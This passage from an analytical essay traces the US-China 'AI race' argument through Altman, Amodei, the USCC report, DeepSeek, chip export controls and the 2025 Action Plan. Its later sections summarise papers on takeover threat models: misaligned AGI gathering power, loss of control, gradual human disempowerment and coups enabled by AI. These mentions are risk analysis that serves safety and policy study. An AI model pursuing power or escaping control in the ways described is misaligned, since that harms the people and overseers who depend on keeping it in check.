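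Altman discussed safety mainly under this last task. He mentioned his earlier idea of an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but offered a second model, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which the US government established in 1998. ICANN coordinates the internet's names and addresses and, unlike the atomic agency, doesn't inspect anyone. A body like ICANN might help friendly countries agree on technical standards, but it couldn't find out whether a rival was secretly training a dangerous system.

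The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety rules, replied the same day that Altman was right about cybersecurity and export controls but fell short on the wider problem. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. By contrast, Altman had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate 14 months earlier.

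Altman's claim that there is no third option is also too strong. Washington and Beijing might agree on limits, or the most powerful systems might escape human control, whether democratic or authoritarian. He had taken the second possibility seriously enough in 2023 to sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

### China and the California safety bill

While Altman was appealing to Washington, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety before release. Transformer describes it as the first American regulatory proposal of its kind. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

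This argument has some merit, because a Californian law would slow American laboratories without directly slowing Chinese ones. How much that mattered would depend on how long the tests took and how far ahead the Americans were, and the slogan included neither figure.

The campaign also exposed a conflict among people who wanted America to win. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that laboratories would have time to be careful, but the campaigners treated the risk of losing that lead as a reason not to require care. If even compulsory safety tests are too great a burden while the United States is ahead, it is hard to see when anyone would use the lead for safety.

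Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued both for regulating American AI companies and for keeping the United States ahead of China. After lawmakers amended the bill, he wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. But in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he said the objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down was "absolutely correct". He proposed slowing China too, through export controls, so that the United States could regulate its own companies without losing its lead.

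Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it covered models based on their cost and size rather than the risk of their uses. The veto is therefore only weak evidence that the argument about China worked.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. He was less hopeful about politics. He saw no strong reason to think AI would naturally favour democracy, and some reason to fear the opposite, because it would make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He concluded that democracies needed the upper hand when "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, arrived. He describes the technology as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On ChinaTalk he asked listeners to imagine a new country of 10 million people, all able to win a Nobel Prize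 in any field.

His "current guess" at how to secure the upper hand was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. It proceeds in five steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips and scales up AI quickly. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
2. The coalition uses its AI to gain clear military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
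3. It offers a growing number of countries a share in the benefits of AI, the carrot, if they support its efforts to promote democracy.
4. Its worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer than by facing a stronger opponent.
5. The democracies turn a lead that may have been temporary into a lasting one. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed.

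Amodei compares the third step to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The precedent is mixed. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Powerful AI could be even harder to share safely, because the same system might help design both medicines and weapons.

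The fourth step is the most doubtful. Aschenbrenner would promise China noninterference, but Amodei hoped that democracies would use their superior AI to "win the information war", by providing channels that autocracies couldn't block and by giving dissidents AI advisers skilled at undermining repressive governments. To Beijing, accepting the offer might mean the end of Communist Party rule. A government that saw the offer this way would have little to lose by continuing to compete, or by trying to sabotage the coalition before it got too strong.

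The essay's reasons for wanting a lead are political. Amodei gave his safety reason on ChinaTalk, and it closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. If the two countries are evenly matched, he said, neither can risk slowing down. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead.

Amodei went further than Aschenbrenner on how to get such a lead. A country can gain one by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for caution, so Amodei preferred to rely as much as possible on export controls, which would widen the gap without reducing that time. He admitted that some acceleration would be necessary and that the whole approach "may be futile". Its weakness, as with the 2022 controls, is that it depends on how China reacts.

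Amodei also explained why he didn't expect the two governments to solve the problem by agreement. One law can make all American companies slow down together, but no authority stands above the United States and China to bind them both. He still favoured trying to cooperate, and thought that treaties or shared goals might make things 10% safer.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but that a race to AGI is a "suicide race" that both sides lose as soon as either finishes, because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. Most safety training, he wrote, teaches a model not to say bad things, which is different from teaching it not to want them. He challenged supporters of the entente to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He rejected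 the excuse that a company might be keeping such a plan secret for commercial reasons, because any company that lost the race would want its competitor's AGI to be under control.

Tegmark wanted countries to press ahead with "tool AI", controllable systems that do specific jobs, such as driving cars or helping to discover drugs. Developers of AGI would have to show regulators a numerical estimate of the risk, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He expected the United States and China to adopt such rules separately out of self-interest, much as both already regulate medicines.

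This works if both governments believe that nobody can control AGI, since neither then gains by building it. A government that thinks it has even a fair chance of control, and that control would bring dominance, may conclude otherwise. Tegmark and Amodei both consider loss of control possible. They disagree mainly about how likely it is and whether it is more dangerous than a permanent dictatorship equipped with AI.

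### The Commission's Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, the case for racing appeared in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report. It made 32 recommendations, and the first of the ten that the commissioners considered most important was about AGI.

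USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX rating", the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others.

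The Commission's version was closer to a large purchasing programme than to the original Manhattan Project, a secret weapons programme under army control. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He said everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". The recommendation doesn't mention alignment, safety testing or what to do if the companies build AGI but can't control it.

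The Commission was much more cautious in its evidence about China than in its proposal. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, describes China as "having mixed success" in AI. It puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and finds that each country has some advantages in data. The chapter documents Beijing's ambition to lead in emerging technologies and its history of national projects, including the one that produced a Chinese atomic bomb in 1964. It also mentions many government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to develop advanced models. Its main findings do not include a claim that China had started a race to AGI.

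The journalist Garrison Lovely made this criticism on the day of publication, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence contractor Palantir, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He asked why the Commission had left out solid evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, if there was any, though he didn't deny that China was racing.

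Lovely also looked at the Chinese government's 2017 plan, the usual source for claims about its ambitions. One target in the plan was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in Lovely's conversion. A commercial forecast already put the Chinese market at $155 billion by then and the American market at $224 billion. The target was only a little above the forecast for ordinary growth, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for a technology that would transform the economy.

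Some of his other complaints matter less, such as that the report refers to a non-existent product called "ChatGPT-3" and describes OpenAI as a model. These mistakes suggest its authors didn't know AI well, but they aren't evidence about Chinese intentions. The report's definition of AGI is a more important flaw. It covers systems "as good as or better than" humans, but then requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first standard is AGI and the second is close to superintelligence, so Congress would not know what it was paying for or when the project had succeeded.

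In the commissioners' defence, they may have seen evidence that Lovely couldn't, since they received classified briefings and the report has a classified annex. Kuiken's first-mover argument also doesn't depend on China already racing. But it does depend on why being first is so valuable, and on whether a slower, more careful American effort would be first anyway. If China is behind and not trying to reach AGI first, the United States has less reason to hurry. In March 2026 the Commission itself published *Two Loops*, a working paper that attributes China's growing advantage to the data its factories produce as they use AI. Winning a race to AGI would not obviously remove that advantage.

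The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Lovely reprinted, asked what would happen after an American victory. In Gwern's scenario, the United States gets AGI a year before China, and Beijing, seeing that AGI is possible, starts a crash programme, perhaps with stolen or copied methods. The Americans could use their year to attack Chinese laboratories, try to buy China off, or enjoy rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern doubted that anyone in favour of racing had decided which. The Commission's recommendation covers only acquiring AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei had at least proposed a bargain with the losing side, however hard it would be to achieve.

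### A change of mind, audience or emphasis

Some of these arguments were new to the public in 2024 but not to the people making them. Aschenbrenner and the Commission had no well-known earlier position on a race to AGI. The others did:

| Speaker | Date | Earlier position | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | July 2024 | 2017, reportedly in private: China has an AGI project, so OpenAI needs public money. 2023, in public: license advanced AI and work with Chinese researchers on alignment | An American-led coalition must win, and there is no third option |
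| Andreessen Horowitz | Summer 2024 | 2023, Marc Andreessen: Chinese dominance is the greatest risk of AI | California's safety bill would let China take the lead |
| Dario Amodei | October 2024 | 2017: a race between the United States and China could lead to safety catastrophes | Democracies should scale up AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries |

Andreessen's position hardly changed; his firm applied it to a particular bill.

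If the *New Yorker*'s account of his 2017 pitch to officials is right, Altman's audience changed more than his argument did. In 2024 he kept international governance in his public message but moved it from the centre to the last of four tasks. He gave no new evidence about China to explain the move. OpenAI's growing need for electricity and data centres may explain part of it, as may a sincere belief that AGI was getting closer and that it mattered more who built it first. His public statements fit both explanations.

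In 2017, Amodei warned that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, quotes the warning in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. Triolo thinks Amodei has since reversed his position, and finds this strange because the dangers Amodei described had become more pressing by 2025.

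Amodei disagrees. He told ChinaTalk that he had long thought it very important to keep the United States ahead of China, and that only his talking about it was new. He said he still feared a race, particularly between equals, and wanted export controls partly to prevent one. Wanting an American lead is consistent with fearing a race if a large lead is achievable and the leader uses it to be careful. Outsiders can't check what he believed in 2017, but his public advice clearly changed. He went from warning about the dangers of racing to recommending scaling quickly, and he cited those dangers as a reason to seek a larger lead.

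He also said his view might change again if someone convincingly demonstrated that AI threatened civilisation, because that could persuade both governments to slow down. But he said the existing arguments were nowhere near strong enough to make two rival superpowers stop. He told safety advocates who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to produce such a demonstration.

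## 2025: winning the race becomes United States policy

Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price, and anyone could download it.

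Within days DeepSeek's app topped Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling R1 the "Sputnik moment" for AI, according to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026). David Sacks, the new White House AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right about Biden's order. According to Transformer, Sacks complained that the order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

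R1 is poor evidence for that complaint, because OpenAI released o1, the model R1 largely replicated, while Biden's order was in force. R1 did show that a Chinese laboratory with fewer chips could follow an American one within about four months.

On January 21 Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers and had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning. Six weeks later Wang co-wrote a paper on how the great powers could deter one another from seeking such a victory.

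### Amodei's one-power and two-power worlds

DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1. If a leading model cost only that much, limiting China's supply of expensive chips seemed to have little point. But on January 29, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls had become more important.

Amodei first disputed what the $6 million meant. The figure covered training one model, not the research behind it. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was a third to a half as many chips as the major American companies had.

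He also thought V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. American companies had developed their comparable models roughly a year earlier, and V3 was weaker than those models by an amount worth another factor of two in cost, so he considered a model eight times cheaper to be normal progress. He thought it was new and important that a Chinese company had been the first to reach that lower cost.

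Amodei argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on smarter models. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have enough chips by then, and argued that the future depended on whether China would too.

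Amodei argued that if China gets the chips, the world will be bipolar, with both the United States and China having powerful AI and advancing very rapidly in science and technology. He doubted that this balance would last. China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base, so a tie in AI might end with China ahead in "everything".

If China can't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have powerful AI, at least for a while. In this unipolar world, they might use their AI to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei called well-enforced export controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips".

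Critics could point out that DeepSeek had obtained tens of thousands of chips despite the controls that began in October 2022. Amodei replied that the controls had never been meant to stop purchases on that scale. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He also thought the reported mixture of DeepSeek's chips showed that the controls were working:

- The H100 had been off limits since its release, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled.
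- The H800, a version for the Chinese market, was legal until October 2023.
- The H20 was still legal. It is worse at training models but good at running them, and Amodei wanted to ban it too.

Without the controls, he argued, DeepSeek would probably have bought only H100s.

By Amodei's own figures, the lead might be short. Suppose the first powerful AI takes a million chips to train, and the number needed for the same result falls fourfold each year. After one year it would take 250,000 chips, and after two about 62,000, not many more than DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025. China would also need chips to run many copies of the system, and its engineers would have to match American gains in efficiency. But on these assumptions the controls would delay China by about two years. That is the lead Amodei had told ChinaTalk he wanted, and it would become permanent only if AI can improve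 itself fast enough to keep the leader ahead, which he called a possibility.

Amodei's argument about the two-power world is also weak. If China's factories would decide a contest between equals in AI, they would still matter when China caught up two years late. The essay doesn't mention alignment or loss of control, although he had told ChinaTalk that time for safety work was a main reason to want a lead. Someone who read only the essay could conclude that the danger depends entirely on who owns the AI.

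404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that American and Chinese dominance "aren't really the only choices". Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial reason to want Chinese laboratories short of chips. He did write that he didn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries and that China should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine, but he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance.

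### OpenAI's requests

On January 23 Trump had signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI, and had given his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The White House asked the public for proposals. OpenAI (2025) sent its own on March 13, and Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in 15 pages. OpenAI connected China to each of its five sets of requests:

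| What OpenAI asked for | How it brought in China |
|---|---|
| A federal law to override state rules on the security of frontier models, with voluntary cooperation instead | States can enforce their rules more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones |
| Export rules that spread American AI through friendly countries and keep advanced chips from China | China will push other countries to adopt its systems, as it did with Huawei's equipment |
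| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the same works whatever the law |
| Government guarantees, tax credits and quicker permits for data centres and power lines | Otherwise investors' money will go to projects that Beijing backs |
| Faster government purchases of AI | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and armed forces |

OpenAI relied heavily on competition with China to justify its copyright request. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use all the data and American companies lost the right to do so, "the race for AI is effectively over". American companies would be at a disadvantage, but they could still pay for licences, and the United States would keep its advantage in chips. OpenAI was in effect telling publishers and authors who wanted payment that their claims threatened national security.

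OpenAI described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled", whereas Amodei had called its staff smart and curious researchers working under an authoritarian government. OpenAI judged R1 to be no better than several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

In 2023 Altman had asked senators for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. OpenAI's submission instead proposed that companies work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" and in return receive protection from state legislation such as California's vetoed SB 1047. The submission sought federal help with testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but didn't mention loss of control.

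Altman returned to the Senate on May 8 for a hearing on winning the AI race. Both parties accepted that the United States should try to win. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That condition leaves little room for the healthy-lead argument, which depends on the leader slowing down at some point. A safety rule that never delays anything can still be useful, for example by making companies publish what they find, but it can't stop a company from finishing a dangerous system.

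### What the Action Plan means by winning

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the plan's authors were Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and a former managing director of Scale AI. Their introduction opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It adds that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits.

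This definition doesn't mention AGI. An ecosystem here means chips, data centres, models and the products that people build on them, and the plan calls for allies to build on American technology. It compares the contest to the space race, although that race had a clear finish when astronauts landed on the Moon. The plan's definition is closer to Sacks's idea of a lead in market share than to a decisive strategic advantage, even though the phrase "global dominance" suggests the latter.

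Most of the plan follows from that definition and does not require anyone to reach AGI first. It calls for removing federal rules that hinder AI and withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" regulations. It encourages open models, which anyone can download, because they could become global standards. It identifies slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a shortage of good models, as the main obstacle to using AI's full potential.

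The Action Plan does address safety. It concedes that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood" and proposes a military research programme on interpretability (working out how models produce their answers) and on keeping AI systems under control, because armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. Such research would also help with alignment. But the plan sets no level of danger at which a developer should stop, and it treats regulation mainly as an obstacle in the race.

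Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it fits the worry about a security dilemma. An official in Beijing who reads that Washington seeks dominance has a reason to distrust proposals for restraint.

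### Two meanings of winning

By mid-2025, people in Washington who wanted to win the AI race disagreed about what winning meant. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory from an economic one, and compares the economic one to securing oil supplies rather than building nuclear weapons.

Biden's officials and Anthropic were mostly concerned with military competition. They thought the first country to build powerful AI might gain lasting dominance, and that each advanced chip sold to China would bring a dangerous rival closer to building it. Biden's officials also talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and job losses. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters as saying that every private conversation "came back to China", and that every move was meant to keep it from getting ahead.

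David Sacks, his colleague Sriram Krishnan and Nvidia saw the race as an economic contest. Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as "harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports. If AGI is far away, the important question is whose technology the world uses. Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips, because he thought cutting China off would push it to develop its own chips. Nvidia called export controls "misguided".

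| | Winning is reaching powerful AI first | Winning is worldwide use of American technology |
|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Biden's officials, Anthropic | Sacks, Krishnan, Nvidia |
| Chips for China | Withhold them | Sell them, but keep the best at home |
| The view fails if | AGI is distant, or being first brings no lasting power | AGI is near and decisive, or China replaces American chips as soon as it can |

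The two sides disagree mainly about selling chips to China. They agree about most other countries, because selling chips to France or Japan spreads American technology without helping China reach AGI. OpenAI could therefore ask for "winning diffusion" and strict controls on China in the same document, and the Action Plan could promote exports to allies while calling for tighter enforcement of chip controls.

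Some scholars reject the idea of a finish line. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that nations have gained wealth and power mainly by adopting new technologies across their economies, not by inventing them first. That history supports Sacks's definition of winning. But it would be a poor guide if AI could take over invention, because no earlier general-purpose technology could improve itself. The case for selling chips therefore depends heavily on Krishnan's confidence that AGI was not imminent.

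### From the H20 to the H200

The administration's decisions on chips reflect this disagreement. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 chip to China, as Amodei had wanted. In July it reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the larger change as a move from withholding American chips to exporting the whole "American AI technology stack", and argues that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

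On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 has roughly six times the H20's computing power. Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell series, remained off limits.

For someone who shares Sacks's aim, this was a sensible compromise. Nvidia would earn money to spend on better chips, Chinese engineers would keep writing software for American hardware, and American laboratories would stay a generation ahead. But judged by Amodei's aim, Washington had let China buy what it most lacked, a chip about six times as powerful as one he had wanted to ban eleven months earlier.

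David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, gives figures that make the sale look unwise. He puts 2026 production of American-designed AI chips at the equivalent of about 6.9 million Nvidia B300s, and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, or 1% to 2.5% as much computing power. If that is right, Chinese laboratories can't just switch to domestic chips, so refusing to sell would hold them back for some time. But Sacks's argument is about later years, and a Chinese industry that is tiny in 2026 could grow quickly with every Chinese laboratory as a guaranteed customer.

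Beijing's import limits on the H200 weakened the arguments both for and against the sale. Chinese laboratories would probably get fewer chips than opponents had feared. The limits also suggest that China intends to end its dependence on American chips whether or not Washington sells them, in which case the sale would give the United States less influence than Sacks hoped.

Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing, because a state set on reaching AGI first would keep such chips from its rival. Sacks could answer that selling chips is how America wins. An official can therefore call for victory and still approve a sale that makes the United States less likely to reach AGI first.

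Some members of Congress preferred to withhold chips from China. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills, and Congress also considered the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised locations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail, partly because of gaps in enforcement and smuggling.

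### Who promoted the race, and for what

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry used the story of a race with China. Liu's article for Transformer, based largely on the study, draws on advertisements, company submissions to government, testimony to Congress and interviews with China specialists. The people and organisations it describes wanted very different things.

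Defence contractors wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said that either the United States would own AI or its adversaries China and Russia would. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

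Another group wanted export controls. It included Eric Schmidt, Anthropic and the research organisations RAND and Georgetown University's CSET. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded RAND, CSET and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most members of the group did not sell chips, and many were worried about AGI itself.

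Others wanted less regulation. The American Edge Project, which Meta funded, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the race with China, and its head warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China surge ahead. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that companies had already begun under Biden to use the race to justify subsidies and public investment as well as deregulation.

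Several of these interests had close ties to the officials making policy. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and Amazon. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who had said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, became an under secretary of state. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally.

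This record shows that the race was a useful argument, but a claim can still be true when the people making it benefit from it. Liu accepts that some advocates have legitimate concerns. Financial interest also can't explain everything, because Nvidia and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same race about selling chips to China. The sensible response is to give little weight to a company's unsupported claims about Chinese intentions, such as Altman's "I've heard things", and to look for evidence from China itself.

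The same caution applies to the study. Hashim edits Transformer, and Liu is a journalist in residence at the Tarbell Center, which supports reporting on AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been warning about the language of an AI race since his 2018 paper with Cave. Liu's article discloses the funding and names Open Philanthropy among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

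## December 2024 to July 2025: the argument that racing defeats its own purpose

Two papers, from December 2024 and July 2025, accept much of what proponents of racing believe but argue that the United States should hold back. If they are right, even a president who cared only about American security would have reason not to race.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that they find in Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over every state without it. The other is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about survival. They ask what else would be true if both assumptions held, without defending either.

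Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI because they think a state that didn't invent AGI could still benefit as it spread through the economy. A slow improvement in military power wouldn't be decisive either, because rivals would have time to keep up or interfere. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, large enough to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. They argue that these same conditions create three dangers, and that a country would have to get past all three to win.

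The earliest danger is war. If an American system could disarm China's nuclear forces, Beijing would have reason to attack the data centres before the system was ready. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this:

- Beijing doesn't realise what is at stake. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- Washington keeps the project secret. That is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
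- Beijing thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

The last case replies directly to the healthy-lead argument. A lead big enough to allow six months of caution may also be big enough to frighten a rival into attacking. Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because the lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal American research, and China has more reason to use force if they can't.

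Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. If capabilities grow fast enough to produce such an advantage, engineers have little time to develop controls, and methods that worked on one system may fail on a much stronger successor.

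If the United States avoided war and kept control of its AI system, it would still face a danger at home. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same superiority over other Americans that the United States had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner hoped that America's constitutional tradition would restrain whoever held this power. Katzke and Futerman reply that constitutional checks depend on nobody being able to overpower everyone else, and that a project run quickly and in secret would give the public little say.

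These dangers don't all require the advantage to be real. Beijing might attack because it believed in the advantage, even if the belief was wrong. A coup requires real superiority, but only over domestic opponents, so a plotter wouldn't need the ability to find another country's nuclear submarines. Loss of control threatens national survival only if the system is very powerful, but competitors feel pressure to cut corners in any race they think has a huge prize. So a race could lead to war and careless development even if it gave the winner no decisive advantage.

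The prize could still outweigh these dangers, and Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational government would go ahead. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of losing control, with fatal results. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If Washington considers those outcomes equally bad, building carries a 10% risk and waiting carries a 20% risk, so it builds.

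The example leaves out war. If building also carried a 15% chance of a ruinous war, the United States would come through safely only 76.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.9). The risk from building would then be 23.5%, and waiting would be safer. Even without any risk of war, waiting would be safer if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (Their table works only if the column player's payoff comes first, the reverse of the usual order.) If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10r and racing is worth 1 + r, so restraint is better once r is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why they think inspections could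 be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

That result depends on the low value Katzke and Futerman give to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would want to race whatever the other did, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. They justify the low value by assuming that states want security, not expansion. But Amodei's "eternal 1991" goes beyond defense, and a leader who wanted such a victory and trusted the engineers to deliver it safely might rank it above mutual restraint.

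### Five risks, and alignment removes one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also grant the four assumptions behind the case for racing, then list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The right-hand column shows which of these ways depend on a decisive advantage.

| Risk | How it could happen | Does it need a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AGI | Systems with the wrong goals gather power and resources, which help with almost any goal | No, but the AI must be able to overpower people |
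| Misuse of aligned AGI | A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else | Yes |
| Preventive war | A country attacks to stop its rival from getting AGI | No, but leaders must believe in one |
| Accumulating disruption | Rapid changes weaken one institution after another until society can't recover | No |
| Gradual takeover by aligned AI | Competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions until they have little control left | No |

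Even perfect alignment would remove only the risk of takeover by misaligned AGI. Aligned systems might help people deal with the other four risks, but a coup plotter would also want a faithful system. This objection is important because proponents of racing often treat alignment as the one safety problem a country must solve before it can benefit from winning.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the five risks had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Solving alignment would lower that only to about 19%. The real risks aren't fully independent, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that some may be less likely when others are more likely. Evidence that people can control AGI would suggest a lower risk of takeover but a higher risk of misuse.

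The risks also don't end when a country reaches AGI. Even if the first AGI is well aligned, its successor might be misaligned, or a government might guard its systems well for ten years and then lose them to a faction. The winner would still have to be careful about how it used its advantage.

The list is less convincing as an argument against a race between states. Companies and their customers could hand over control gradually even if Washington and Beijing had agreed not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum connect the five kinds of risk to racing by arguing that a racing country pays less attention to all of them. That is plausible for all five, but they don't estimate how much difference it makes.

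### What a faster pace costs

One of the best arguments for speed is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of alignment, but they argue that the other risks need political and social responses, which better models can't provide. They give three examples: keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, reaching a settlement that gives the loser of a race no reason to start a war, and stopping competition from pushing people to hand decisions to machines.

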